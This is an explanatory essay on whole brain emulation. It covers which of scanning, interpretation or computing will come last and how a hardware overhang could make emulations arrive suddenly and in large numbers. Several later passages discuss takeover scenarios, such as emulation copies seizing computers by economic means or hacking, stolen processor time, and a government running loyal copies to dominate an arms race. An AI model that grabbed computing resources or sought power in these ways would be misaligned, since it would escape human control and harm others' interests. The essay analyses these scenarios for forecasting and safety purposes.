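# Which obstacle to whole brain emulation will fall last, and whether emulation would arrive suddenly

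## What has to be ready before a brain can be emulated?

Whole brain emulation, informally called uploading, is a proposed technology for running a brain on a computer. It would involve recording the structure of a particular brain in fine detail, building a model from the recording, and running the model, which would then behave as the brain would have behaved, and for the same reasons. Nobody has yet emulated any brain, human or animal, to that standard, and it may be impossible, but the goal is definite enough to list what it would require. The usual list comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The requirements are a way to scan the brain, a way to interpret the scan, and a computer able to run the resulting model.

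These three depend on different sciences and funding sources, so there is little reason to expect them all to be ready in the same year. The order in which they arrive will largely determine whether the first emulation is a lone, very expensive machine or is soon followed by many others.

### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. To run an old program on a new machine, a programmer can watch what the program does, guess how it works, and write a new one that seems to do the same. Or she can write an emulator, software that makes the new machine act like the old one, and run the original program on it unchanged. The economist Robin Hanson applies this analogy to brains in *The Age of Em*. The analogy is appealing because a programmer who writes an emulator doesn't have to understand the program it runs.

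Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal version. Describe a system by its internal state $x$, a rule $f$ that takes the present state and the current input $I$ to the next state, and a rule $g$ that turns the state into output:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A second system *simulates* the first if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives nearly the same outputs. It *emulates* the first only if its internal rule is also the same $f$, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. No model of a brain could pass even the first test for long if it were applied strictly. Circuits of as few as three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny errors in the starting state grow until the two runs diverge. The roadmap therefore suggests a looser standard, that the model's errors should stay below the noise a living brain already tolerates, so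 that whatever the emulation does is something the original might have done.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, make the same distinction using the example of a diary. A large language model (a program that learns to predict text) trained on someone's diary may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. A better language model would not fix this, because a diary contains far less information than is needed to identify the writer's brain among the many that could have produced the same text.

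Brain emulation can succeed to different degrees. A model might produce only brain-like activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. It might show the full range of human behaviour and learning without reproducing a particular person. Or it might keep most of the memories and skills of the person whose brain was scanned, which Sandberg and Bostrom call an individual brain emulation. Only this last kind starts with a particular adult's training.

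Each of these grades requires an inventory of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, but not a theory of how the brain thinks. If the inventory and rules are right, the model should reproduce the brain's thinking. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that, in practice, modellers need some higher-level understanding to know which data matter and to tell whether the model is working.

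### What scanning, interpretation and computing each supply

*Scanning* means recording the structure of a particular brain, and where necessary its molecules, in enough detail to build a model. Researchers currently do this by chemically preserving a dead brain, cutting it into thin sections and imaging each one. The central product is a *connectome*, a map of all the neurons in a brain (or in part of one) and the synapses, or junctions, between them.

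*Interpretation* turns the scan into a model that runs. Software has to trace each cell through the stack of images, find the synapses, recognise each neuron's type, and assign it the equations and numbers that govern its behaviour. Researchers have to discover those equations first, which is why Sandberg's later work calls this requirement simply "neuroscience". Zanichelli and colleagues list recording activity in living brains as a separate capability, but such recordings serve mainly to find out how neurons behave and to check models against that behaviour, so they count as part of interpretation.

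*Computing power* covers the memory to hold the model, processors fast enough to update it, and connections to pass signals between processors. An emulation also needs a virtual or robotic body and surroundings, but according to the roadmap, simulating these would take little computing power compared with simulating the brain.

A single neuron shows how the work divides. Suppose three others, A, B and C, connect to it. It adds up the signals that arrive within the same millisecond and fires if the total reaches 1, which is about the simplest rule in use. A signal from A adds 0.6, one from B adds 0.5, and one from C subtracts 0.4 (the numbers are invented). If signals from A and B arrive together, the total is 1.1 and the neuron fires. If a signal from C arrives with them, the total is 0.7 and the neuron doesn't fire.

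The scan shows that A, B and C connect to this cell. If it misses C, the model neuron will fire at times when the real one would not. Interpretation has to supply the cell's threshold, the strengths of the three connections, and the fact that C inhibits the cell while A and B excite it. Some of this may be visible in the images, since strengthening a synapse appears to change its size and shape. But many synapses are "silent" because they lack a receptor in the cell membrane, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that these look the same as working ones in electron micrographs. Even a complete wiring diagram can therefore leave the modeller unsure which connections carry signals.

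Interpretation also has to supply the rule for how the numbers change. In many synapses, the change depends on the order in which the two neurons fire, to within a few milliseconds. If A fires just before our neuron, the link between them may strengthen, say from 0.6 to 0.62. If A fires just after, the link may weaken. A brain learns through changes like these in its synapses and wiring, which are called *plasticity*. A model without plasticity could respond to the world for a while, but Sandberg and Bostrom expect it would be a severely confused mind, unable to form new long-term memories.

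The remaining requirement is computing power. Simulating one neuron takes little of it, but a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a simple model neuron needs 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory and one to ten million operations a second.

No requirement can substitute for another. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that even a perfect scan of a brain's wiring is useless without a working model of how neurons behave, and vice versa.

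### The unknown level of detail

The neuron in the example was a single point that added up numbers. Real neurons have branches that do some computing of their own, dozens of kinds of ion channel, and a complex internal chemistry. A model's *level of detail* is the scale at which it represents the brain, which determines how much of this it has to include.

Sandberg and Bostrom adapt a scale of eleven levels of detail from the neuroscientist John Fiala, running from abstract modules of the mind down to quantum interactions within molecules. The disagreement is over the levels in between. One level treats neurons as simple spiking units. The next divides each neuron into many small compartments, each with its own voltages and ion channels. Successively lower levels add the concentrations of small chemicals inside the compartments, the concentrations of proteins, the states of protein complexes,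 and eventually individual molecules. In an informal poll at the Oxford workshop, participants generally settled on the range from spiking units to small chemicals, though two were more hopeful about coarser models and two thought the first emulations might have to go down as far as protein complexes.

The poll depends on the assumption that some level of detail is sufficient for emulation. Physicists can predict a laser's behaviour without following its atoms, because the large-scale pattern is insensitive to small-scale details, but they cannot do this with a turbulent fluid, where small eddies keep feeding into large ones. Emulation is possible if brains resemble the laser at some manageable scale, but not if they resemble the fluid all the way down. Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still list which biological details matter as a central, unresolved question.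 Their candidates include glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), direct electrical links between neurons, and the many chemicals that modulate how whole circuits respond.

This one unknown makes all three requirements uncertain. If protein concentrations turn out to matter, for example, scanning would need a different or additional method, because electron microscopes show shapes and very little chemistry. Interpretation would need rules for thousands more ingredients, and the computer would have many more quantities to update.

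The three dates need not move by the same amount, though, and the date for interpretation might even move the other way. Sandberg and Bostrom observe that the understanding required tends to fall towards the bottom of the ladder, because the basic mechanics of molecules is well understood, whereas what a region of the brain computes is not. The computing required rises steeply in the same direction. A project could therefore, in principle, make up for some missing biological insight with a finer model and a much bigger computer, provided that the scan had captured the extra detail. The roadmap suggests that early emulations may have to be more detailed than later ones because nobody will yet know what is safe to leave out.

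### The latest of three dates

Since an emulation needs all three, the first one cannot come before the slowest of them:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{scan}},\ T_{\text{interpretation}},\ T_{\text{compute}})$$

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, bases his forecast on this rule and adds the condition that some project must have the budget to buy the computer. $T_{\text{compute}}$ is therefore the first year in which somebody could afford to run one emulation in *real time*, with one second of brain activity taking one second to compute. A project that had more money or accepted a slower emulation would reach this point sooner.

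If scanning were ready in 2045, interpretation in 2060 and computing in 2040 (all invented dates), the first emulation would come in 2060. The table shows what happens when progress on one of the three speeds up.

| Change | Scanning | Interpretation | Computing | First emulation | Years computing has waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2045 | 2060 | 2040 | 2060 | 20 |
| Computing 5 years sooner | 2045 | 2060 | 2035 | 2060 | 25 |
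| Scanning 10 years sooner | 2035 | 2060 | 2040 | 2060 | 20 |
| Interpretation 10 years sooner | 2045 | 2050 | 2040 | 2050 | 10 |
| Interpretation 20 years sooner | 2045 | 2040 | 2040 | 2045 | 5 |

Faster computing doesn't bring emulation forward, but it means more computing is available per dollar when emulation arrives. If a dollar buys ten times as much computing every decade (also an invented figure), the money that would have paid for one emulation in 2040 pays for a hundred in 2060. If computing is ready in 2035 instead, the money that would have paid for one emulation that year pays for about three hundred in 2060. This surplus is the hardware overhang. Faster scanning doesn't change the date either, but it gives laboratories 25 years instead of 15 to build up a stock of scanned brains. Only faster interpretation brings emulation forward, because interpretation arrives last, and it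 does so only until something else becomes last. In the bottom row, interpretation arrives twenty years earlier, but emulation arrives only fifteen years earlier because it then has to wait for scanning.

For the roundworm *C. elegans*, the wiring diagram and the computing power are ready, but the data on what its neurons do is not. The worm has 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Computers have long been powerful enough; Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2008 that existing machines could handle the far larger brains of snails and flies. Yet the most advanced worm model described in the 2026 memo reproduces basic movement and cannot learn. Schons blames the shortage of data on neuron activity, since the best recordings capture only about half of the neurons, and only in worms held still.

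The rule needs care because the table changes one date while holding the others fixed, and in reality the dates affect each other. Better scans give neuroscientists more data, and the roadmap warns that slow progress in one field can reduce interest and funding in neighbouring fields. Faster progress on a requirement that is not last might therefore still bring emulation forward by speeding up the one that is.

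Uncertainty about when each requirement will be ready also pushes back the expected date of emulation. If scanning, interpretation and computing are each equally likely to be ready in 2040 or 2060, independently of the others, each has an average date of 2050. But all three are ready in 2040 only one time in eight. In the other seven cases, at least one isn't ready until 2060, so the average date of the first emulation is the middle of 2057. Taking the latest of the three average dates can therefore give too early a date for emulation, even if each separate forecast is reasonable.

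### A finished emulation is a file

A surplus of computing would matter much more because, after the first emulation, copies would be far easier to make. A working emulation consists of data and the software that runs it, so it can be copied like any other file. The file would be large. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate about 10,000 terabytes for a model that divides neurons into electrical compartments. But a second copy would need only another machine to run on, not another scan or new neuroscience.

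An emulation's *template* is the person whose brain was scanned to create it. If the template was a good engineer, every copy starts as one, with no years of schooling to pay for. Hanson imagines training one emulation for a job and then copying it a million times. How many copies could run at once when the first emulation works depends on how much computing power each copy uses and how much people can afford by then.

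## Why would spare computing power make emulation arrive suddenly?

The idea that emulations could be numerous from the start comes from a debate about artificial intelligence (AI) in general. Several AI researchers had used the price of computers to forecast when human-level AI would arrive. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, for example, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines to match the brain's processing power in the 2020s, and observed that AI programs tend to improve as fast as their makers get better hardware. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) reduced such forecasts to two premises: computers more powerful than a human brain will be inexpensive within several decades, and once they are, somebody will probably write the software for human-level AI within another two decades. If both are right, human-level AI will probably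 exist before 2060.

Sandberg summarised their reply in the blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). He thought computers probably would get that cheap, but he doubted that clever software would follow. Better hardware had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision. But since 1970 hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold, and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, without comparable growth in machine intelligence. He thought this was because much of the research has to happen in sequence, since researchers need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. So 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working for ten.

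Shulman and Sandberg then argued that if hardware is the main obstacle, the first human-level AI will need about the biggest computer its makers can afford. They will have little computing power left for a second copy, and the number of copies can grow only as computers improve. If software is the main obstacle, computers will go on improving for years while researchers look for the missing ideas, and when the program finally works, its makers can run many copies at once. AI should therefore arrive gradually if it comes early and abruptly if it comes late. Sandberg added that it was hard to argue coherently that AI would arrive both late and smoothly.

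That last claim is weaker for brain emulation than for AI. If emulation required modelling protein complexes, it might come very late and still need the largest computer in the world, so its arrival would be gradual. How suddenly emulation arrives depends on how long computers have been powerful enough by the time scanning and interpretation are ready.

In the same blog post, Sandberg suggested that more work on scanning and neuroscience might make emulation possible while computing was still scarce, and so produce a gentler transition than late AI would. But he warned that the neuroscience might get stuck, in which case "hardware overhang applies to brain emulations too". Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) similarly concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation would, broadly speaking, be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its impact more gradual.

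AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, a reference page on AI forecasting, defines an overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody develops the software, and people can divert that hardware to running them. If the software comes before that hardware, the first system is very expensive and such systems stay rare. For emulation, the "software" is a finished model of a scanned brain, and either scanning or interpretation might delay it.

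### The argument in five premises

Applied to emulation, the argument needs five premises:

1. Computing keeps getting cheaper while scanning or interpretation holds emulation up.
2. Once one emulation works, people can copy it at little cost.
3. People can divert existing computers to running the copies.
4. More computing buys more emulations, or faster ones.
5. Many emulations, or a few very fast ones, would change the economy or the balance of power if they appeared at once.

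If all five are true, the world could go from having no emulations to having enough to matter faster than anyone could build new computers to run them.

For spare computing power to make emulation arrive suddenly, other customers have to keep paying for better computers, since nobody will spend decades buying machines for emulations that don't exist. Cheaper computing must also do little to remove the remaining obstacle. If models of neurons improved as fast as computers did, as Moravec observed of AI, interpretation could never fall far behind. Shulman and Sandberg found a weak link between better computers and progress in many areas of AI, but their evidence came from computer science, and the link in neuroscience could be stronger or weaker.

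The size of the overhang also depends on how much computing each emulation needs. Suppose researchers get interpretation to work by modelling far more of the brain's chemistry than they had planned. The extra detail would then use some of the hardware that looked like a surplus. A long delay in interpretation therefore does not prove that the overhang will be large, because the difficulty that caused the delay may also have increased the computing each emulation needs.

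The premise that emulations could be copied easily is probably the safest, since a finished emulation is a file. Even at the roadmap's 10,000 terabytes, sending it over a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take only about nine days, and anyone who received it could pass it on. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* assumes that such copies could replace human workers in almost every part of the economy.

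If the first emulation needed specially designed chips, though, a copy of the file would be of little use until someone made more of those chips. The argument works best if emulations run on computers that people already own in large numbers.

Most existing computers will already be in use, and their owners will switch them to emulation only if it pays better than their current use or if a government orders them to. The machines also have to be suitable. A million phones might together perform as many operations per second as a supercomputer, but they couldn't exchange signals between model neurons quickly enough to run one brain in real time.

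Theft would be another way to get hold of machines. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* (artificial general intelligence), a talk about joint work with Shulman, Salamon suggests that the copies of a single person might take over hardware by economic means or by hacking. Eckersley and Sandberg think the danger of emulation depends heavily on how easy it is to steal processor time. They judge emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to processor time, but more likely to destabilise international politics if theft is easy. Thieves could also divert computers much faster than buyers, since they wouldn't have to negotiate.

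A project with enough computing power to run a thousand emulations in real time might instead run one emulation a thousand times faster, or ten of them a hundred times faster. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) assumes that the cost of an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, up to perhaps ten million times human speed. He presents this as a reasonable assumption, not a measurement. The actual limit depends on how far engineers can divide a brain's activity among processors working in parallel.

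Whether extra copies or extra speed would help more depends on the task. A thousand copies of an emulation could each answer a different customer. A single emulation thinking a thousand times faster would do better on a research problem in which every step depends on the one before, though it would still have to wait for physical processes such as the growth of a cell culture.

Hanson notes that factories can make machines quickly, while people take many years to raise and train. Each extra machine per worker helps less than the last, so the number of workers limits the size of the economy. If factories could make substitutes for workers too, Hanson thinks the economy might double every month or even every week, instead of about every 15 years. Human wages would fall to the cost of running the machines that compete with them.

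An overhang of spare hardware would supply only part of this, by allowing one large jump in the number of workers at the start. Hanson says in the talk that he is describing the world after the transition has settled down, and an economy that doubles every month needs factories that can keep producing computers at that pace. Even the initial jump would matter economically only if there were many emulations and they were cheap enough to compete with people.

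A shift in power could require far fewer emulations. Salamon imagines an arms race in which one side is four years ahead, as she says the United States was with the nuclear bomb. If that side gets emulation first and has enough hardware to run its researchers a thousand times faster, its four-year lead becomes 4,000 years of working time. Salamon presents this as a benefit, since the leading side could use the time to design more careful safety measures for AI. Sandberg, in *Why early singularities are softer*, worries that a sudden breakthrough in AI would give whoever made it first a strong advantage and tempt everyone to compromise on safety.

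Both scenarios require one group to control a great deal of computing power and to stay ahead while using it, but emulations need not be cheaper than ordinary workers. A government might pay a hundred million dollars for an emulated weapons scientist who could do a century's thinking in a year, even if no company would pay that much for an emulated accountant. The group might also be unusually well coordinated. Shulman argues that competition would favour sets of related emulations whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the whole.

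### How fast the surplus grows

The size of the jump depends on how long computing has been waiting and how quickly its price falls. Let $B$ be a fixed budget, and let $T_c$ be the year in which that budget first pays for the computing that one real-time emulation needs. If the price halves every $d$ years, the price of one emulation in year $t$ is

$$P(t) = B \cdot 2^{-(t-T_c)/d}$$

Suppose the last obstacle falls in year $T$. The number of emulations that the budget can run on arrival is then

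$$N = \frac{B}{P(T)} = 2^{(T-T_c)/d}$$

The table shows this calculation for a budget of one million dollars and a price that halves every 2.5 years, a figure assumed to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Years computing has waited | Halvings in price | Price of one emulation | Emulations for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $1,000,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | $62,500 | 16 |
| 20 | 8 | about $3,900 | 256 |
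| 30 | 12 | about $240 | 4,096 |

After thirty years of waiting, the million dollars would pay for 4,096 emulations running in real time. If cost is proportional to speed, and engineers can make an emulation run 4,096 times faster than real time, the same money would instead pay for one emulation that lived through about eleven years every day.

The last ten years of waiting add far more emulations than the first ten, so the final number is very sensitive to how quickly prices halve. If prices halved every five years instead of every 2.5, the thirty-year wait would give 64 emulations instead of 4,096.

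By the same formula, if emulation needs ten times as much computing as people expected, offsetting the increase would take 3.3 halvings, or a little over eight years. After thirty years the budget would then pay for about 410 emulations. If emulation needs a thousand times as much computing, the budget would pay for only four.

The million-dollar budget comes from Sandberg's 2014 model, which defines the *overshoot* as the number of emulations this sum can run when emulation first arrives. He chose a million dollars because an emulation at about that price would start to compete economically with a human. If the machine lasted five years, it would cost $200,000 a year before electricity, which is more than most people earn. But the emulation could work through the night, and its owner could choose a template who was very good at the job.

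Now suppose that computing power is the last obstacle. Sandberg's model allows a project to spend up to a billion dollars on its computer, so the first emulation might appear as soon as a billion-dollar machine can run one. With the price halving every 2.5 years, an emulation would still cost $62.5 million after ten years, about $3.9 million after twenty, and about $1 million after 25. For most of that time, everyone would know that emulation worked, but only governments and very rich organisations could afford one.

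In this case the overshoot at the start is about 0.001. A million dollars would buy a thousandth of the necessary computer. If the model could run slowly on a smaller machine, the same money would buy one emulation that took nearly three years to simulate one day.

Twenty-five years may be too long, because the formula assumes that the emulation program never gets more efficient. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Shulman quotes Hanson's expectation that engineers would cut corners in the first working emulation and easily find "several orders of magnitude" of savings, after which further savings would quickly get harder to find. Three orders of magnitude would cut the cost of an emulation from a billion dollars to a million without any improvement in computers. This is only a guess, since nobody has a human emulation to test it on. If Hanson is right, though,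 emulation could go from rare to competitive in a few years, even if computing power was the last obstacle to fall.

What counts as an overhang also depends on the budget chosen. At the same halving time, a billion-dollar project can afford its first emulation 25 years before a million-dollar project can. If interpretation is ready at the end of those 25 years, the million-dollar project has no surplus, because it can afford exactly one emulation. The billion-dollar project can run about a thousand, or perhaps one that is a thousand times faster. A thousand extra workers would hardly affect the economy of a large country, but they might be decisive in Salamon's arms race.

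### Cheap emulations and numerous emulations

Overshoot measures how cheap one emulation is. AI Impacts' definition concerns something else, namely how many emulations the world's existing computers could run. People often move from one to the other without noticing, as if a low price guaranteed a large number. To get from the price to the number, one also needs to know how many suitable computers there are:

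$$N_{\text{world}} = \frac{V}{P}$$

Here $V$ is the cost, at current prices, of replacing all the world's computers that could run an emulation, and $P$ is the price of the computing that one emulation needs.

Suppose those computers are worth a trillion dollars (an invented figure). If each emulation needs a billion dollars' worth of computing, they could run 1,000 emulations. At a million dollars each, they could run a million. At $240 each, the price after thirty years of waiting in the table above, they could run about four billion. Salamon speaks of going rapidly to "billions of copies", but on these figures that would require a very long wait and every suitable computer in the world running only emulations. If owners diverted a tenth of the computers, they could run about 400 million emulations at $240 each.

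Emulations priced at a million dollars might be competitive enough to begin replacing some highly paid people. But even if every suitable machine ran one, there would be only a million emulations, compared with a world workforce of more than three billion. Their further spread would depend on how fast factories could build computers.

A world that had spent enormous sums on data centres might have enough computing power to run several thousand emulations, even if each cost a hundred million dollars. Hardly any employer would want one at that price, but a government that could take control of the data centres might want all of them.

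The amount of computing a dollar buys and the world's total computing capacity can grow at different rates. Falling prices raise both, but higher spending on computers raises only total capacity. If prices halved every 2.5 years and the world's yearly spending on computers doubled every five, then after twenty years a million dollars would buy 256 times as much computing as before. The world's computers could do roughly 4,096 times as much, because yearly spending would also have grown 16-fold. Even if prices stopped falling, capacity could keep growing as long as people built more data centres than they retired. A stall in the price of computing would therefore limit how cheap emulations were when they arrived, without necessarily limiting how many could run.

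The arrival of emulation would change the price of computing. The formula for $N$ uses the price just before the last obstacle falls, when nobody is yet buying machines to run emulations. If emulations were profitable, companies would compete for existing machines and bid up their price until factories could supply more. After a wait of twenty years, the first customer might well get 256 emulations for a million dollars. But giving a million customers the same deal would take the whole trillion dollars' worth of computers, most of which would belong to people already using them.

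## How does the arrival differ when computing, scanning or interpretation comes last?

If computers are powerful enough twenty years before emulation arrives, the overhang formula gives the same number of emulations whether scanning or neuroscience caused the delay. The two arrivals would still differ in how much warning people got, how many people served as templates, and how far ahead the first team was.

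Sandberg discusses the three orderings in one short paragraph of his 2014 paper and gives figures for the overshoot separately. The table adds the remaining details.

| | Computing last | Scanning last | Interpretation last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Years of working animal emulations | Probably years, as scanners improve | Possibly very little |
| Emulations per $1 million on arrival | 0.001 to 1 | Possibly a vast number | Possibly a vast number |
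| Templates | As many as sponsors can afford to run | Few | Perhaps many, if laboratories have stored scans |
| First team's lead | Short and worth little | Perhaps years, if scanners are hard to build | Perhaps short but worth a great deal |

The row on numbers comes from Sandberg, as do the entries on warning for computing and interpretation and the prediction of few templates if scanning comes last. The rest of the table, including the whole row on the first team's lead, is inferred from how the technologies work.

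The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists nearly the same three technologies in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to the book, he thinks the order in which they arrive affects how much warning people will get.

### Computing last

If computing comes last, scientists can already scan brains and turn the scans into working models, but they can only afford computers big enough for brains smaller than a human's. Sandberg therefore expects plenty of warning, because animal emulations would show that the method works before anyone could scale it up to a human.

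Neuron counts give a rough idea of how long the warning might last. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, a macaque about 6 billion and a human 86 billion. Suppose the computing needed is proportional to the number of neurons, and the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, as in the earlier examples. A laboratory with a fixed budget could then run a mouse emulation about 26 years before a human one, and a macaque emulation nine or ten years before. But success with mice would probably attract money. If a government spent a hundred times as much on the human emulation as the laboratory had on the mouse, the gap would shrink from 26 years to nine.

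The first human emulation might also be slow. A machine with a hundredth of the necessary processing power could emulate a person at a hundredth of normal speed if it had enough memory, and Sandberg thinks memory will very likely be sufficient many years before processing power is. A reply that takes ten seconds to speak would take about 17 minutes to compute. Hardly anyone would pay for the work of an emulation that slow, but it would show that human emulation was possible about 17 years before the same budget could buy a machine that runs one in real time.

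At first there would be very few emulations, and their electricity use might limit the number even after computers became affordable. In most of Sandberg's simulated futures, an emulation uses significantly more energy than a living brain. He thinks this is especially likely to matter when emulation comes early and computing is the last obstacle.

Scanners would already be working, so sponsors could use more than one template, but the few suitable machines in the world could emulate only a few people. Sponsors would have years to look for good candidates, and could use slow emulations to find out who coped well with being emulated.

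The first team should gain little from its lead. Rivals would know from the animal work that the method was sound, and they could estimate when a human emulation would become affordable. If prices halve every 2.5 years, a rival a year behind could catch up by spending about a third more on its computer. Meanwhile, the first team would have one emulation, or perhaps a few.

Chips designed for simulating cells might change this calculation. *OpenWorm and differential technological development* is a 2014 online discussion about whether to fund OpenWorm, an open-science project to model the roundworm cell by cell. One participant suggested that manufacturers might redesign their chips for simulating cells if that became a major use of computers. Another replied that the market would have to exist first, and that specialised chips would make the models harder to modify and improve. Both could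 be right if the redesign came after the first successes. It would then shorten the period in which emulations were possible but rare.

### Scanning last

If scanning comes last, the neuroscience will be finished and computers will be cheap before anyone can record a whole human brain in enough detail. Sandberg says that a few brains may then serve as templates for many emulations. He doesn't give a reason, but the most likely one is that the first scanners will be slow and expensive.

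Suppose the only scanner takes six months per brain, and a million dollars buys 256 emulations when the technology arrives. After a year, the team has scanned two brains and can run as many copies of each as it can pay for. If the two people were a surgeon and a physicist, a company that wanted an emulated accountant would have to retrain a copy of one of them. Copies would also share the weaknesses of the person scanned. If one copy of the surgeon became depressed after a month in a virtual office, thousands of others would too.

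Hanson doesn't expect a shortage of templates. In a comment that is evidently his, below his post about Sandberg's simulation, *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, he accepts that the first scans will destroy the brain but expects people to make enough of them to fill an economy of emulations. In his 2012 talk, he predicts that most emulations will eventually be copies of perhaps 300 people, because employers will choose the most productive workers from the whole human population. The number of templates could therefore be small by choice, but 300 people selected from billions would be a much better workforce than the first two people scanned.

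Sandberg doesn't say how much warning there would be if scanning came last, but there would probably be a lot. Each larger animal could be emulated as soon as a scanner could handle its brain, and a budget big enough for 256 humans would already pay for about 300,000 mice. Outsiders could also track how much brain tissue laboratories could image in a year. Sandberg regards scanning as basically an engineering problem that might take about a decade once serious work starts.

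This warning wouldn't make the arrival more gradual. People might know ten years ahead roughly when the first human scan would be ready, and still see thousands of emulations start within months of that scan. They would at least have time to pass laws, and computer owners would have time to decide who could rent their machines.

The first team's lead would depend on how hard its scanner was to copy. If scanning a human brain took a purpose-built plant with hundreds of microscopes, a rival who started late might need years to build another. But the rival could do without a scanner by stealing a finished emulation.

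### Interpretation last

If interpretation comes last, Sandberg thinks the breakthrough could come suddenly, perhaps after a long period in which society at large saw no progress and thought the field hardly worth monitoring. He says it would also be hard to predict. Forecasters often estimate how long a project will take from similar past projects, but they won't know which projects are similar to interpretation until researchers have learned a great deal about the problem, and by then it will be too late for the comparison to be useful.

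Suppose modellers have everything right except one rule that keeps synapses stable. Every emulation would behave sensibly for an hour and then deteriorate. After twenty years of this, the project would seem to have failed, even though the scans, computers and nearly all the equations were ready. A team that found the missing rule could then apply it to every stored scan within days.

Specialists might still see it coming. Anyone measuring the models would notice if they deteriorated after an hour one year and lasted a day the next. Progress on animals would be another sign. Schons thinks the first emulations of simple organisms such as fruit flies or fish larvae could arrive within years, with mice and humans later. But animals would give less warning than if computing came last. Once the equations worked for a mouse, they might need only modest changes for a human, and the human scans and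 the computers would already exist. The 26-year gap between mouse and human in the earlier calculation could shrink to a few years.

If the breakthrough came late, computers would also be more efficient. In Sandberg's late cases where neuroscience is the last obstacle, emulations need very little power, which makes the overshoot larger.

If interpretation comes last, many brains might already have been scanned by then. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes scanning and interpretation as largely independent problems, so laboratories could keep collecting scans before neuroscientists could interpret them. Eckersley and Sandberg suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscience fully understands them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. Presumably they mean emulations of different people, since anyone with enough computers can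 make more copies of the same person. They call this prediction weaker than their main conclusion and more dependent on the scenario.

The stored scans would help only if they contained what the finished theory needed. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023), an essay on whether to speed up brain mapping, lists several things that a connectome leaves out, including information stored in gene expression and the receptors for neuropeptides (small signalling molecules). If the missing rule depended on one of these and the scanners hadn't recorded it, laboratories would have to scan new brains, and scanning would become the last obstacle.

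If scanning destroys the brain, a large library of scans would consist mostly of people who had donated their brains at death, many of them old or ill. Governments and employers would probably prefer to scan someone they had chosen, which would take longer than using an existing scan.

If interpretation comes last, the first team's advantage would be mostly knowledge, perhaps only a few equations and a method for fitting them to a scan. Rivals would already have scans and computers, so one leak might let them catch up within weeks. Even a short lead could be very valuable, though, because at the thousandfold speed in Salamon's arms race, one month would give the team 83 years of working time.

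### How far ahead the first team would be

In a 2008 argument with Shulman, Hanson thought that dozens of groups would try to build an emulation once the cost of a project with a 1% chance of success fell below a billion dollars. News that somebody had succeeded, even at enormous expense, would attract much more investment. He couldn't imagine many ways to emulate a brain, so he thought rivals wouldn't have to start again with a new method, and he doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

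Hanson also thought the first team to make an emulation work might not be the one that profited most. Somebody would still have to make emulations cheap, which he expected to depend on thousands of small improvements and on dealings with suppliers, distributors and regulators. He thought a leading country might at most dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution.

Shulman thought the leader could do far more than that. It could copy intelligent people who had the right expertise and shared an ideology. It would then have millions of experts, all with the same aims at the start, rather than having to compete for a few thousand. These copies could buy up much of the world's hardware and use it to improve emulation further. He also imagined that a government with a large share of the world's computers on its territory could develop emulation in secret and then turn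 its server farms over to copies of people it trusted.

Hanson replied that companies would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and that such people probably would not be unusually loyal to one another. He pointed out that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. Shulman answered that a government that understood the stakes would take over any company about to release emulations. He added that the project could keep its copies from diverging by regularly restoring them from saved versions.

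Hanson and Shulman were partly describing different orderings. Hanson's race begins with an emulation that may be too expensive to sell, as it would be if computing came last. Computers would then have to improve for years before they could run Shulman's millions of experts, and by that time rivals would have emulations too. Shulman's scenario needs a lot of spare hardware on the first day, so it fits much better if scanning or interpretation comes last. It also needs the copies to remain loyal, and we can't infer from the ordering whether they would.

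Hanson thought the order mattered. In a 2011 blog comment, he replied to a guess that models of cells would be ready last by writing that this would unfortunately "imply a more disruptive transition".

His view partly conflicts with that of Eckersley and Sandberg, who see a possible advantage in having the scans before the neuroscience, because a larger variety of templates would make it harder for the copies of one person to dominate. Both preferences would be met if scanning came first, interpretation second and computing last, but they conflict if computing is already cheap. If the cost of computing halves every 2.5 years, waiting five more years to collect scans would quadruple the number of emulations each dollar could run.

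Eckersley and Sandberg also connect the size of the lead to secrecy. They think publishing the technology would make it safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations, but might make it more dangerous if all computers are easy to break into. They tentatively favour openness. Their advice would matter most if interpretation came last, because the first team's lead would then consist largely of something it could publish.

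### The case for speeding up scanning and interpretation

If emulation is safer when computing comes last, one might try to develop scanning and interpretation sooner, as Sandberg suggested in *Why early singularities are softer*. He thought people could begin at once. Slowing down computers would have a similar effect, and he mentioned it as a precaution against a late breakthrough in AI, but he asked who would want to do it.

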